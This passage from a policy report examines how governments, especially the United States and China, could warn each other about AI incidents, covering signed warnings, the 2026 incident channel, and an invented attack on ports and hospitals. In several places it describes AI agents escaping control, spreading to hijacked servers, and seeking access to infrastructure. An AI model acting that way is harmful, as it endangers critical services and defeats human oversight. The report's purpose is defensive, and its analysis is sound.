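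Suppose an American company's AI agent is attacking a Dutch electricity operator. The Netherlands believes it could ask the United States to have the agent's servers shut down without having to show that any state was behind the attack. The United States denies that states have a general duty to stop attacks launched from their territory, but accepts that it should respond to the request. Neither government thinks that success is guaranteed. Supporters of the duty say it requires a reasonable effort, given what a country can do, and most do not expect states to monitor all traffic on their networks.

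The Medicare breach would be a weak case under these rules. The intrusion was over before OpenAI found it, so the US government had nothing to stop, and there is no public sign that the government knew earlier. Many states also limit the duty to attacks with serious consequences. A government that learned of such a breach might still have to tell the victim. Austria considers informing the injured state the minimum, while Italy thinks a state should share relevant information but sees no general obligation to do so.

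A duty that applies only once a government knows about an attack can encourage it not to ask its AI companies awkward questions. Norway and several other countries partly address this by including attacks that a state should have known about, but New Zealand holds that any duty should cover only what a state actually knew. Domestic laws that require developers to report would make such ignorance less common, and an authenticated warning from the victim would make it very hard for a government to claim that it didn't know.

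France holds that if a state ignores such a warning, the victim may respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the other state comply. France does not accept that the failure to act alone justifies force. Both governments therefore have a reason to make clear in their messages whether they mean an attack by a state's own forces or a state's failure to stop a company in its country.

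### Proving who sent the message

A forged warning could itself cause a crisis. AI can copy an official's voice from recordings and produce a convincing video call. Identity documents are also easy to imitate. According to the Lieber Institute's workshop report, North Korean hackers allegedly used ChatGPT to make fake South Korean military identity cards, which they sent to researchers and journalists. A duty officer should therefore never treat a familiar face or voice as proof of identity.

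Kahl proposes that the United States and China agree on ways to verify text and voice messages, and that each promise not to use AI to simulate or manipulate the other's communications. Each government would give up little by making this promise, and breaking it would damage a communication channel that both need. The promise would not stop a criminal or a third state from forging a message, so the verification methods matter more.

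The usual way to authenticate a written warning is with a digital signature. The sender has a private key, which is a secret number, and the recipient has a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the message to produce the signature, and the recipient uses the public key to check it. If a forger changes even one character, the check fails. Officials should exchange the public keys in person, because a forger who substituted a false key could then sign messages that pass the check. Each message also needs a number and a time, so that the recipient can tell if someone records a real warning in March and sends it again in June.

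AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography in 2026, so the two governments have reason not to rely on one method of signing. As a backup, they could exchange lists of random numbers through their embassies, much as they once exchanged the hotline's paper tapes. The sender and recipient would use each number once to calculate a short code from the message. With a suitable formula, even an attacker with unlimited computing power would have only a tiny chance of producing the right code for a false message. However, couriers would have to keep replacing the lists.

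If a minister insists on speaking, the recipient should hang up and call back on a number exchanged in advance. Each speaker should then read out a single-use code word from a sealed list, because someone who has taken control of the telephone system could redirect the return call. Both sides should confirm the important points in signed text before anyone acts on them, which also prevents disputes about translation.

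A valid signature proves only that someone used the right key. The message may still be false, the key may have been stolen, or the sender may not have had permission to send it. Governments can reduce the last two risks by requiring two officials to sign each urgent message with separate keys, and by agreeing how to cancel a stolen key. Some of the regular test messages should carry a deliberately invalid signature, to check whether the officer on duty rejects them.

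### Whether a safety channel encourages risk-taking

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the harm. A channel for warning rivals about accidents could encourage this. A general might approve a more aggressive cyber operation, believing a quick message would calm the other side if the operation went wrong. A government might let companies test agents with fewer restrictions for the same reason.

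The danger is real but probably limited. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one incident in ten would lead to a confrontation without a channel and one in fifty with one. Incidents would have to increase fivefold before the channel stopped reducing the number of confrontations. But each extra incident would also do damage, so a much smaller increase could still do more harm than the channel prevents.

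A crisis channel would give companies less reason to take extra risks than it would give military and intelligence agencies. It would not protect a developer from lawsuits, regulators or angry customers, and a firm that is careless for commercial reasons is unlikely to be thinking about a line between foreign ministries. The agencies, however, choose how much risk of a confrontation to accept and could use the channel to limit the consequences. The public record of the nuclear hotline is too thin to show how much having a channel encourages them to take risks.

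Governments can keep most of the channel's benefit while still holding senders responsible for accidents. A government that sends a warning should get a fair hearing and time to show its evidence, but the victim should still be able to claim compensation. The sender should also have to explain within a month or so what it has changed to prevent a repeat. If the same unit or company causes another incident through the same fault, the victim should be able to cite the earlier explanation and demand that the sender stop using the system until it has fixed the problem.

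## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but they have published almost nothing about how it will work. Those missing details matter a great deal because China left earlier lines between the two countries unanswered in several crises.

### From the Beijing summit to the September agreement

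Biden administration officials met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and China's Foreign Ministry announced afterward that the two governments would set up a dialogue on AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would also discuss a "protocol" to keep powerful AI models away from non-state groups, probably within four to eight weeks. Koh and Elmgren (2026), in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, record both statements and argue that the dialogue should include a way to report incidents.

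By July, former American officials were defending the talks as good for US security. They expected to learn about China's progress in AI and its weak points, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little.

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. Lim and Kok reported that he proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports and that China had not yet said whether it accepted. Leaving chips out probably helped, since China could otherwise have asked for looser controls in return for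 joining.

The AI talks were part of a round of trade consultations, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. Bessent then said the two sides had agreed on a formal mechanism that included an emergency hotline. Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026) records that a New York Times reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry to confirm this on 24 September.

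President Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced the agreement late on the last day, and the Chinese government published its own version on 26 September. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

### Two versions of the agreement

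The American text is in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com quoted both governments' passages on AI in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Super intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
| Dialogue | The two countries have "established" it | The two sides agree to establish it |
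| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Both agreed to establish it | Both agreed to establish it |

Both passages are only three sentences long. Neither calls the channel a hotline, defines an incident or commits either government to report anything.

The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI". The Trump administration uses its term for all AI, so for now the two sides differ only in wording. That difference could cause trouble in a binding text, because most specialists use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A duty officer who read the word that way could decide that the text covered none of the incidents of 2026.

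### What is known about how the channel will work

Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. No public statement explains who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out on 17 November.

Bessent's description would cover an American company's agent breaking into a Chinese ministry. It would less clearly cover criminals attacking both countries with a model anyone can download, or an attack whose victim cannot tell which model is involved. In both cases a government would have useful evidence to send, but the incident might not involve "its" model.

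*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, offers a rare look at the Chinese side's plans. Someone involved in the negotiations for China told Yuyuan Tantian that the two governments had left specific issues for November because time was very short in September. The commentary says they should settle which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what to do if a government fails to report. The last of these would make the channel more than a voluntary arrangement. The commentary is not an official position, but Yuyuan Tantian clearly had access to officials.

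It isn't clear which Chinese ministry is in charge. On 8 October a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would meet and how senior the participants would be. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the "competent department" but did not name it, according to Beijing Daily's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Bessent and He, who negotiated the agreement, mainly handle economic relations. Their presidents listen to them, but a channel for emergencies also needs an office with technical staff on duty at night.

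### Whether the November dialogue took place

On 10 November, Bessent said that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel. Five days later, an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the dialogue as due in November.

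By 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue had met, and there is no public evidence of a working line. Officials may have met quietly, or they may have missed the date. The presidents are due to see each other again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), where they could announce progress.

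### The record of earlier lines

China and the United States set up a hotline between their capitals in 1998 and added the Defense Telephone Link for their armed forces in 2008. Koh and Elmgren list four crises in which China did not answer or use these lines, and Ruhl describes one in which the military line apparently helped.

| Year | Crisis | Line | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The US bombs the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Capitals' hotline | Calls went unanswered |
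| 2001 | A US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | Capitals' hotline | Calls went unanswered |
| 2020 | China fears a surprise American attack | Defense Telephone Link | The US reportedly used it to reassure China |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan | Defense Telephone Link | China left it dormant |
| 2023 | A Chinese balloon crosses the United States | Defense Telephone Link | China left it dormant |

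In 2020, General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, allegedly promised to call his Chinese counterpart before any US attack. President Lyndon Johnson's hotline message to Moscow about the USS Liberty served a similar purpose in 1967.

The Defense Telephone Link is also slow, because officials must give 48 hours' notice to set up a call. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could have spread through its systems three times in that period, so the link is unsuitable for a first warning about an AI incident.

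Meetings between the two armed forces have been more durable. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, officers from both countries meet to discuss how to avoid accidents at sea and in the air. In September 2001, they held a special meeting about the Hainan collision five months earlier. China cancelled the talks in August 2022 over Pelosi's visit, but they resumed in April 2024. IAPS concludes from such cases that dialogues between the two countries can last if they meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and offer both sides something of practical or strategic value.

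That conclusion is reasonable for meetings but applies less to emergencies. The maritime talks survived partly because they could stop for 20 months and start again, but a warning that an AI agent is inside a power company's network cannot wait that long.

### American and Chinese explanations

American writers usually argue that China treats communication as a political favour and withholds it to show anger. After Pelosi's visit, China cancelled several military dialogues related to the Defense Telephone Link, and the link became unusable in practice, although China did not formally suspend it. According to Koh and Elmgren, American officials also worry that China will demand concessions in return for joining a channel, as it has with earlier ones.

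Some Americans instead blame slow decisions in Beijing. If a Chinese officer needs approval from senior leaders before answering the phone, a call may go unanswered while those leaders decide on their position. The American caller could easily mistake this delay for a refusal.

Chinese officials tend to blame the American conduct that led to the crisis. In February 2023, China's defence ministry said it had refused a call from the US defence secretary because the United States, by shooting down the balloon, had not created the right atmosphere for talks. Chinese officials have also compared crisis lines to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. This is the moral hazard argument, in which a reliable line would make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, and China, which wants them to stop, would have to live with the risks they take.

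Each of these explanations probably accounts for part of the record. If slow decisions are the problem, the two governments can agree beforehand that duty officers may acknowledge a message and pass it to technicians without asking a minister. China's objection to American patrols applies much less to a warning about escaped AI agents, because such a warning doesn't help the US Navy. Political anger is the hardest problem to design around, but the line worked in 2020, when China had a strong interest in hearing what Milley had to say. The channel is therefore most likely to survive a quarrel if the warnings regularly help protect China's own networks.

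### A voluntary channel run by civilians

Koh and Elmgren propose a narrow channel for sharing technical facts about urgent incidents. Using it would be voluntary, and neither government would make enforceable commitments. It would cover risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse by criminals, malfunctions, loss of control and theft of a model by a third party. Officials would not use it to argue about attribution, exchange intelligence or debate AI policy.

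The definition of an incident sets a high threshold. An AI system must malfunction, behave unexpectedly, or be misused or compromised in a single event that endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The Medicare breach would almost certainly not qualify. The Hugging Face break-in might have qualified while the agents were still active, if anyone had known who was running them. The two governments would also exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep the operators in practice, and these messages could cover smaller cases.

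They suggest that the State Department lead the American side, because it already runs the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center and is setting up a bureau for emerging threats. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main contact with AI developers, would provide technical help. The director could come from the State Department and the deputy from CAISI.

In China, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the lead AI regulator, which oversees security assessments of models before their release. The regulator could also lead. It has technical staff and is close to senior leaders, so a warning might reach someone who understands it without first going up through the political hierarchy. The regulator is a Communist Party body and a state body under two names, and one recommendation is that it take part as the state body.

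A voluntary channel is easy to agree on, but it also makes it easy for either government to stay silent. One argument is that both will use it if they fear the same incidents. Possible signs of shared fear include China's 2025 emergency response plan, which puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and the Trump administration's greater concern about AI risks after Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model. Similar fears give both governments a reason to set up the channel, but don't guarantee that an official will use it to report an embarrassing accident.

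The two researchers accept that neither country has a well-developed system for companies to report AI incidents to their government. They still want work on the channel to start now because setting it up will take time.

### A standing dialogue with industry and the military

In a broader proposal for IAPS, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing US–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. Officials would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, routinely share information about incidents and domestic rules, set up notification procedures, and meet after each incident to review what happened.

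A coordinating group led by appointed representatives of both governments would oversee smaller groups that include technical officials, companies, and cyber security specialists from both civilian agencies and the armed forces. This structure comes from the maritime agreement, and the two countries would introduce it in phases. Existing military channels would deal with military AI in the physical world, such as drones.

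The reviews are the most valuable addition because, with only a voluntary channel, a government has no scheduled time to ask why a warning came late. Companies could also answer questions about their logs.

If the incident line is part of a larger dialogue, a dispute over another subject could stop it. For example, China might pull out of the whole dialogue in response to an export ban. The two governments could protect the line by putting it under its own short agreement, which would stay in force if the dialogue stopped.

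The dialogue's routine work may matter more than its structure. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing should talk regularly before an emergency. Officials who have already discussed a minor incident will know who their counterpart is and what that person can find out.

### A hotline and shared criteria

Ruhl wants an AI hotline that covers both civilian and military systems, either as a new line or through an agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones. In one of his scenarios, an American military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US armed forces would want to tell the Chinese navy that whatever the drone did next was unintended.

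In his other scenario, a company in a third country trains an advanced AI system that starts accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China finds out and calls the United States, and the two may have only minutes to respond. Neither government caused the incident, and the people best able to stop the system are in the third country, which is not part of the call.

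Ruhl sees support for such measures on both sides. An American national commission on AI proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has praised the 1972 agreement as a model for managing US–China competition.

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, LaRoche argues for shared criteria so that both governments recognise the same events as incidents. Yuyuan Tantian's commentary likewise gives priority to defining what counts as a major risk and what behaviour counts as serious loss of control. It also mentions deepfakes that damage public trust. Koh and Elmgren's definition would exclude most of those because it requires danger to life or property. A Chinese official might therefore send an urgent alert about a fake video that an American official regards as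 a matter of free speech.

The two governments are more likely to agree about cyber attacks. They could begin with a short list of incidents: an AI agent that enters another country's systems without permission, an AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure, and the theft of an advanced model. Officials on each side could then separately decide whether the Hugging Face and Medicare cases fit the list, and compare their answers. They don't need a shared theory of AI risk to do that, and any disagreement would show which words in the list need changing.

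### A new line or the existing ones

Koh and Elmgren find that the existing hotlines between the two governments are too slow and too easily disrupted by political disputes. The people who answer them also lack technical knowledge of AI, and the governments have no agreed procedures for discussing it. A separate hotline with trained staff would address most of these problems and would be easier to keep open when the two militaries stop talking.

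The main objection to a new AI channel is that China left the old lines unanswered for political reasons and could do the same with this one. Extra lines also cause confusion. If an AI-enabled attack disables air traffic control in both countries, officials might have to choose between the hotline linking the two capitals, the military link, the cyber hotline agreed in 2015 (whose status is unclear), and the new AI channel. Two officials could easily send conflicting messages on different lines.

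The United States and China would do better to create a new office for AI incidents, with its own staff and message format. Whether the messages travel over new equipment matters much less. The two governments should agree that this office receives the first technical message about any suspected AI incident, and that leaders and generals cite its reference number when they use their own lines.

### Civilian or military hosts

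Koh and Elmgren prefer civilian hosts because military contacts are especially sensitive to political shocks. The record only partly supports this. The calls that China ignored in 1999 and 2001 were made on the hotline between the capitals, before the military link existed. In August 2022, China also suspended civilian talks on climate change and civilian cooperation against drug trafficking. A civilian office is probably safer, but a serious crisis could also stop contact through it.

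Civilian hosts have another advantage for AI-enabled cyber attacks, because CAISI and the Chinese regulator already deal with the companies that hold most of the evidence. Companies in either country would also be more willing to send records to their own civilian agency if they did not expect the records to go straight to the other country's military.

A civilian office may not know what its country's armed forces are doing. If the State Department assured China that an intrusion was not an American operation and then learned that it was, China would have good reason to doubt every later message. The civilian office should have a military liaison officer on call who can check before the government denies anything. The American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center has a similar arrangement, with a State Department director and a military deputy. Incidents involving drones or other weapons should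 go through the link between the armed forces, especially if the memorandum they agreed to sign shortens the 48-hour notice.

### Attacks attributed to a state

The hardest choice is whether the channel should cover attacks that one government blames on the other. Koh and Elmgren would handle clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state through other mechanisms. This protects the channel because an official who receives an alert knows that, unlike the American message to Russia in 2016, it isn't an accusation. The official can then pass it to technicians without first preparing a denial.

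But the exclusion could cover the attacks most likely to cause a war. Suppose AI agents on servers in China shut down pumps at an American water company. For the first few hours nobody knows who is responsible, so the United States can use the channel. Then American intelligence agencies conclude with moderate confidence that a Chinese military unit is behind the attack. If the exclusion now applies, the two governments would stop using the line with the most expertise just as the risk of retaliation rises. By going silent, the United States would also reveal its conclusion to China.

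The American judgement might be wrong. The United States might also have identified the right unit but misread the unit's intent, if the unit had released an agent to map the water company's network and lost control of it. In that case China would urgently need to tell the United States which servers to block, but the exclusion would discourage it from using the channel.

The channel should cover any kind of attack but allow only certain kinds of message. Either government could use it to send technical facts, ask questions, or state that an operation was unintended, no matter who seemed responsible for the attack. Accusations, threats and demands for compensation would go through embassies or the leaders' hotline. In the example, the president could accuse China over the hotline while technicians used the channel to work on getting the pumps running again.

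Under this rule, a state that attacked deliberately could use the technical line to find out how much the victim knew. The victim should therefore remain free to send nothing, as the United States might reasonably have done during the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Leaving that decision to the victim is safer than a blanket exclusion because, although espionage can often wait, an incident such as a failing water supply needs an immediate response.

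### Two governments or many

Koh and Elmgren favour a channel between only the United States and China because the two countries lead in advanced AI, and because having fewer members means less to negotiate and fewer competing agendas. They would leave room for others to join later.

China officially wants broader arrangements as well. On 28 September, a reporter suggested that the new channel looked more like the American approach of safety alerts between particular parties than China's usual support for multilateral rules. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, but that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue. Trump has less interest in a wider body. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes'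 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation may be slow, and that California could go first, build trust and let others follow. California is home to several leading developers and already receives some incident reports from them, so its officials could usefully discuss reporting forms and safety tests with Chinese counterparts. But they cannot run a crisis channel, because they could not reassure China about the American armed forces.

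Countries outside a purely bilateral channel could suffer an attack without being warned. If the United States and China had told only each other about the firewall campaign of early 2026, at least 53 other affected governments would have heard nothing. The September agreement would not have required anyone to warn Australia about the Medicare breach. That breach did not affect China's networks or, as far as anyone knows, its interests, so American officials would have had no reason to mention it on the new line.

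The United States and China may also discuss other countries' networks without involving those countries. Suppose an escaped AI agent spreads from a Chinese shipping company to ports in Peru and Kenya. An American alert to China might list weaknesses in the ports' systems. Peru and Kenya would want that list so they could fix the weaknesses, and they would not want two foreign governments with large intelligence services to have it first.

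Those governments also benefit if the channel works. If someone attacks an American company through servers in Vietnam, a quick exchange between Washington and Beijing makes either government less likely to retaliate against machines in Vietnam. A universal channel that took ten years to negotiate would do little for Vietnam in the meantime.

The two governments should therefore start with a channel between themselves and add a duty to warn other affected countries. Whichever government sends an alert would also send the relevant technical facts to the national incident response team of every country it knows to be affected, preferably at the same time. It could leave out intelligence sources and its discussion of intent with the other power. The UN directory already lists technical contacts for many of these countries. A government outside the channel could ask either power to pass a question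 to the other and report the answer.

The risk that wider warnings could leak and make the other government less candid is a good reason to keep the political messages private, but a weak reason to withhold a server address that Kenya could block. The United States and China may still warn friendly countries before others. To discourage this, they could publish each year how many countries they warned and the average delay, without describing the incidents.

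## Running a joint response, hour by hour

Crisis management begins once a warning arrives and someone has to decide which machines to disconnect, whom to ask for help and what to tell the public. When an AI-enabled attack affects several countries, their governments have to make some of these decisions together, usually before they know who carried it out.

### Who would take the decisions

The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025) sets out who does what at three levels when a cyber crisis crosses borders, though it is not binding. Technicians exchange evidence through the CSIRTs network. EU-CyCLONe, which connects the national authorities for cyber crises, assesses the consequences and proposes ways to limit them. Ministers in the Council decide on the political response, including any diplomatic steps.

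Each country stays responsible for its own hospitals and ports, and CyCLONe cannot order anyone to disconnect a server. A government that needs more help can turn to the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private incident response companies, which should start work within 24 hours of a request. If the crisis spreads well beyond computer systems, the country that holds the Council's rotating presidency can activate a broader procedure, the Integrated Political Crisis Response, to bring the main decision-makers together. Member states still lack a common scale for the severity of incidents, and CyCLONe has until June 2027 to agree on one.

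In the United States, agencies would meet in the Cyber Unified Coordination Group. According to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, a think-tank commentary, the group is an informal forum, and CISA, the national coordinator, has no clear power to direct other agencies. The government also cannot make most private companies cooperate. The commentary recommends giving CISA more authority. It also recommends giving the group a physical operations centre, because a large attack could disrupt the networks officials would use to communicate. The centre would bring together CISA, the Department of Energy, the FBI, the armed forces, intelligence agencies and local governments. That list does not include the State Department, although a cross-border attack would require someone at the centre who can speak to other governments.

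China's National Emergency Response Plan, issued in February 2025, puts the Cyberspace Administration of China, in its role as a Communist Party body, in charge of coordinating the response to cyber incidents. Officials must immediately report an incident that could become a major one, whatever its current grade. For unlikely but extreme events, they should raise the response level decisively. In the gravest cases, national leaders can set up a command body that includes the armed forces. The plan has no procedure for warning a foreign government.

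China's emergency response plan names AI security among the things officials should monitor, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, but its list of incident types mentions only network, data and information security. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) goes further than the plan's text when it describes China as classifying AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. A Chinese standards committee has since added guidelines for grading and responding to AI incidents, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Another issue of the newsletter describes a report from the World Internet Conference, which has close ties to China's cyberspace regulator. The report proposes cross-border warnings and international emergency procedures that could halt the deployment of a model.

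### An invented attack on hospitals and ports

The following scenario is invented. At 1 a.m. on a Saturday in Europe, AI agents start disabling systems at a container terminal in Rotterdam, a group of hospitals in Milan and the port of Ningbo in China. It is 8 a.m. in Ningbo and 7 p.m. on Friday in Washington. The agents run on machines rented from an American cloud company. They use a model that anyone can download, so its developer cannot see or stop them.

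#### The first hour

The terminal calls the Dutch national incident response team, and the hospitals call the Italian one. The Dutch team shares the addresses the agents are connecting from, and the Italian team finds the same addresses in its own evidence. The port of Ningbo reports to the Chinese national team, which is outside the EU network and does not yet know about the other victims.

The Dutch team then contacts the cloud company's security desk and CISA. It gives them the addresses, the time the attack began and a phone number, and explains that cranes and hospital laboratories have stopped working. It says the pace of the attack suggests AI is involved, but offers no view on who is responsible.

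The team asks the company to keep its logs, isolate the machines from the internet and copy their memory and disks. The company should leave the machines on until it has copied them, because an agent's current instructions and passwords may exist only in memory, which a shutdown would erase.

Duty officers can send the message, and the company can isolate machines that are breaking its terms of service, without a minister's approval. American law also lets officials require a provider to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a court order. Under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, one country can ask another to have data preserved for at least 60 days. Italy, the Netherlands and the United States belong to the convention, but China does not, so a Chinese request would depend more on goodwill.

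During this hour, the technical teams do not name a suspect. The Dutch and Italians do not break into the American machines, even if they know how. The company deletes nothing and does not tell the account holder what it has found.

#### Six hours

By 7 a.m. in Rotterdam, the company has isolated 40 machines, but the agents keep opening new accounts with stolen payment cards. Because the attack has seriously affected two member states, CyCLONe activates on the technicians' advice and gathers national officials on a call. In Washington, CISA convenes the coordination group.

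The company's logs show that the same machines are attacking Ningbo. The United States therefore has evidence that China needs, and a reason to send it quickly, because China may see a list of American addresses and conclude that the United States is behind the attack. The American duty officer sends the evidence through the AI incident channel if it is working, and otherwise to the Chinese national team, with a copy through the embassy.

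In its message, the American team lists the addresses and says that the machines are in the United States and that the company is isolating them. The team adds that officials are still checking whether any part of the US government is involved, and asks the Chinese team to report attacks from any other addresses. The Chinese team may be writing at the same moment to ask whether the attack is American. Each side should answer the other's message separately, so that neither mistakes a warning for a reply.

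The Europeans now want the company to cut off much more computing power, including every account opened that night in one of its data centres. Some of those accounts belong to innocent customers. The company can suspend them under its contracts, but its lawyers will probably want a written request from the US government. It isn't clear which official would sign one, given the limits on CISA's authority. The company's chief executive may end up making the decision.

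The United States does not deny involvement until its agencies have answered, and China does not block American companies in retaliation. The Europeans wait to publish the addresses until the company has copied the machines, because whoever is behind the attack would then know which machines to abandon.

#### One day

By Sunday morning the hospitals are sending patients elsewhere and ships are waiting outside both ports. Italy has asked for help from the Cybersecurity Reserve. CyCLONe briefs the Council on the damage and what it expects next, and ministers want to know whether this was a hostile act.

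Chinese officials have another deadline, because their national plan says that authorities should generally hold a first press conference within 24 hours of a major incident. If Beijing has heard nothing reliable from Washington by then, its spokesman may tell the public that the attack came from the United States, when the attackers may only have used machines there and have no other connection to the country.

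A senior American official therefore sends a second message before the press conference, reporting that the armed forces and intelligence agencies have found no sign of government involvement and describing what they checked. The four governments agree to say publicly that AI agents caused the disruption, that the agents ran on rented machines in the United States, and that nobody has established who started them. They also promise to make no accusations before Wednesday at noon. Only ministers or national leaders can authorise that promise, and it should have an end date because no government will agree to withhold accusations indefinitely.

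The governments do not impose sanctions or put their forces on alert during this period. They can keep investigating and defending their own systems.

Outside specialists could help with the analysis. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House report (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), recommends cross-border rapid-response teams, starting with the AI safety institutes of allied countries. Such a team could reach Milan or Rotterdam within a day. Ningbo would have to rely on Chinese specialists and whatever evidence the others sent.

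#### Three days

By Tuesday the agents are no longer running at the cloud company, but technicians have found two copies on hijacked servers in Malaysia. The United States sends the Malaysian national team the addresses and asks it to isolate those servers. Malaysia decides how, because the other governments have no authority there.

Governments now request evidence more than help with containment. Italian and Dutch police ask for copies of the disks through formal legal channels. The Chinese team receives the log entries about Ningbo. The disks also contain files the agents stole from the port, and American intelligence agencies might like to read them. If the United States wants China to share evidence next time, it should seal those files and tell China that it has them.

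The first machine's disk shows that a person rented the machine and instructed the agents to extort money from port operators. The instructions do not mention hospitals. The agents seem to have reached Milan through a software supplier that also served the Rotterdam terminal. This evidence suggests that criminals lost control of their tools, although a state could have planted the instructions.

Allies sometimes announce together who they believe was behind an attack. In December 2024, Britain and the EU jointly blamed Russia for a cyber threat, which Chatham House cites as a powerful political signal. China, the United States and the two European governments are unlikely to sign one statement, but they could still show each other their texts a few hours before publication and mark which findings they share. Until then, none of them presents a suspicion as a conclusion.

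### Where people fall behind

In the scenario, the agents open a new account every four minutes. The table compares that pace with invented but plausible human delays.

| Step | Time people need | New accounts in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff realise that a fault is an attack | 25 minutes | 6 |
| A reviewer at the cloud company checks one account | 35 minutes | 8 |
| An American official gets approval to write to Beijing | 3 hours | 45 |
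| Four governments agree on a public statement | 5 hours | 75 |

The company would need nine reviewers working at once to keep up with new accounts, and more to reduce the backlog. Automation would help most at this step. It could also shorten the first delay by comparing faults at different hospitals.

The message to Beijing is slow for another reason. The address list needs no political judgement but has to wait while officials agree on a sentence about American involvement. They could send the list immediately and the sentence later. Taking five hours over the public statement does not help the agents, and a hurried statement could do more harm than a late one.

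### Letting machines and companies act first

Governments can remove some delays by approving certain actions before an attack. Roberto Baldoni, the first head of Italy's national cyber security agency, proposes a way to do this in an article for CEPA, a policy institute in Washington. Once an attack met conditions set by the government, companies could take narrow, reversible steps on systems they control, such as revoking access, isolating machines or suspending an agent. Public authorities would have to approve anything beyond those limits, including entering an adversary's or a third country's systems.

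A case from 2022 supports the first part of this proposal. Hours before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Microsoft detected destructive malware in Ukrainian networks, alerted the country's government and sent new protections to users of its security software. The company could act quickly because it was changing its own product.

Chatham House's report recommends a similar approach for governments, in which set conditions would activate emergency powers to demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions, with judicial limits and public scrutiny. It also recommends that AI developers build in ways to stop a model. In the scenario, a law granting those powers would have established who could sign the request to the cloud company, but the developer's controls would not have worked on a downloaded copy of the model.

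Automation can go further than isolating a machine. *PHOENI2X* (Fysarakis, Lekidis and colleagues, 2023) described an EU-funded project to write response plans as instructions that a computer can carry out, such as adding a rule to a firewall. The project also aimed to connect operators of essential services with national response teams and CyCLONe, so that they could exchange alerts in a standard form.

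False alarms will sometimes cause automatic isolation to disconnect innocent customers. Suppose that isolating an innocent customer for an hour does one unit of harm, and leaving an attacking account connected for an hour does 50. Automatic isolation then does more good than harm if more than about 2 percent of alarms (1 in 51) are genuine. If the innocent customer is an ambulance service and isolating it also does 50 units of harm, more than half of the alarms must be genuine.

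The rules should therefore differ by customer. A cloud company could automatically isolate an account that someone opened an hour ago with a suspicious payment card, but phone a hospital before isolating its systems. Attackers would learn to prefer hospital accounts, so the company would need staff who could phone the hospital within minutes. Every automatic measure should expire after a short time unless a person renews it.

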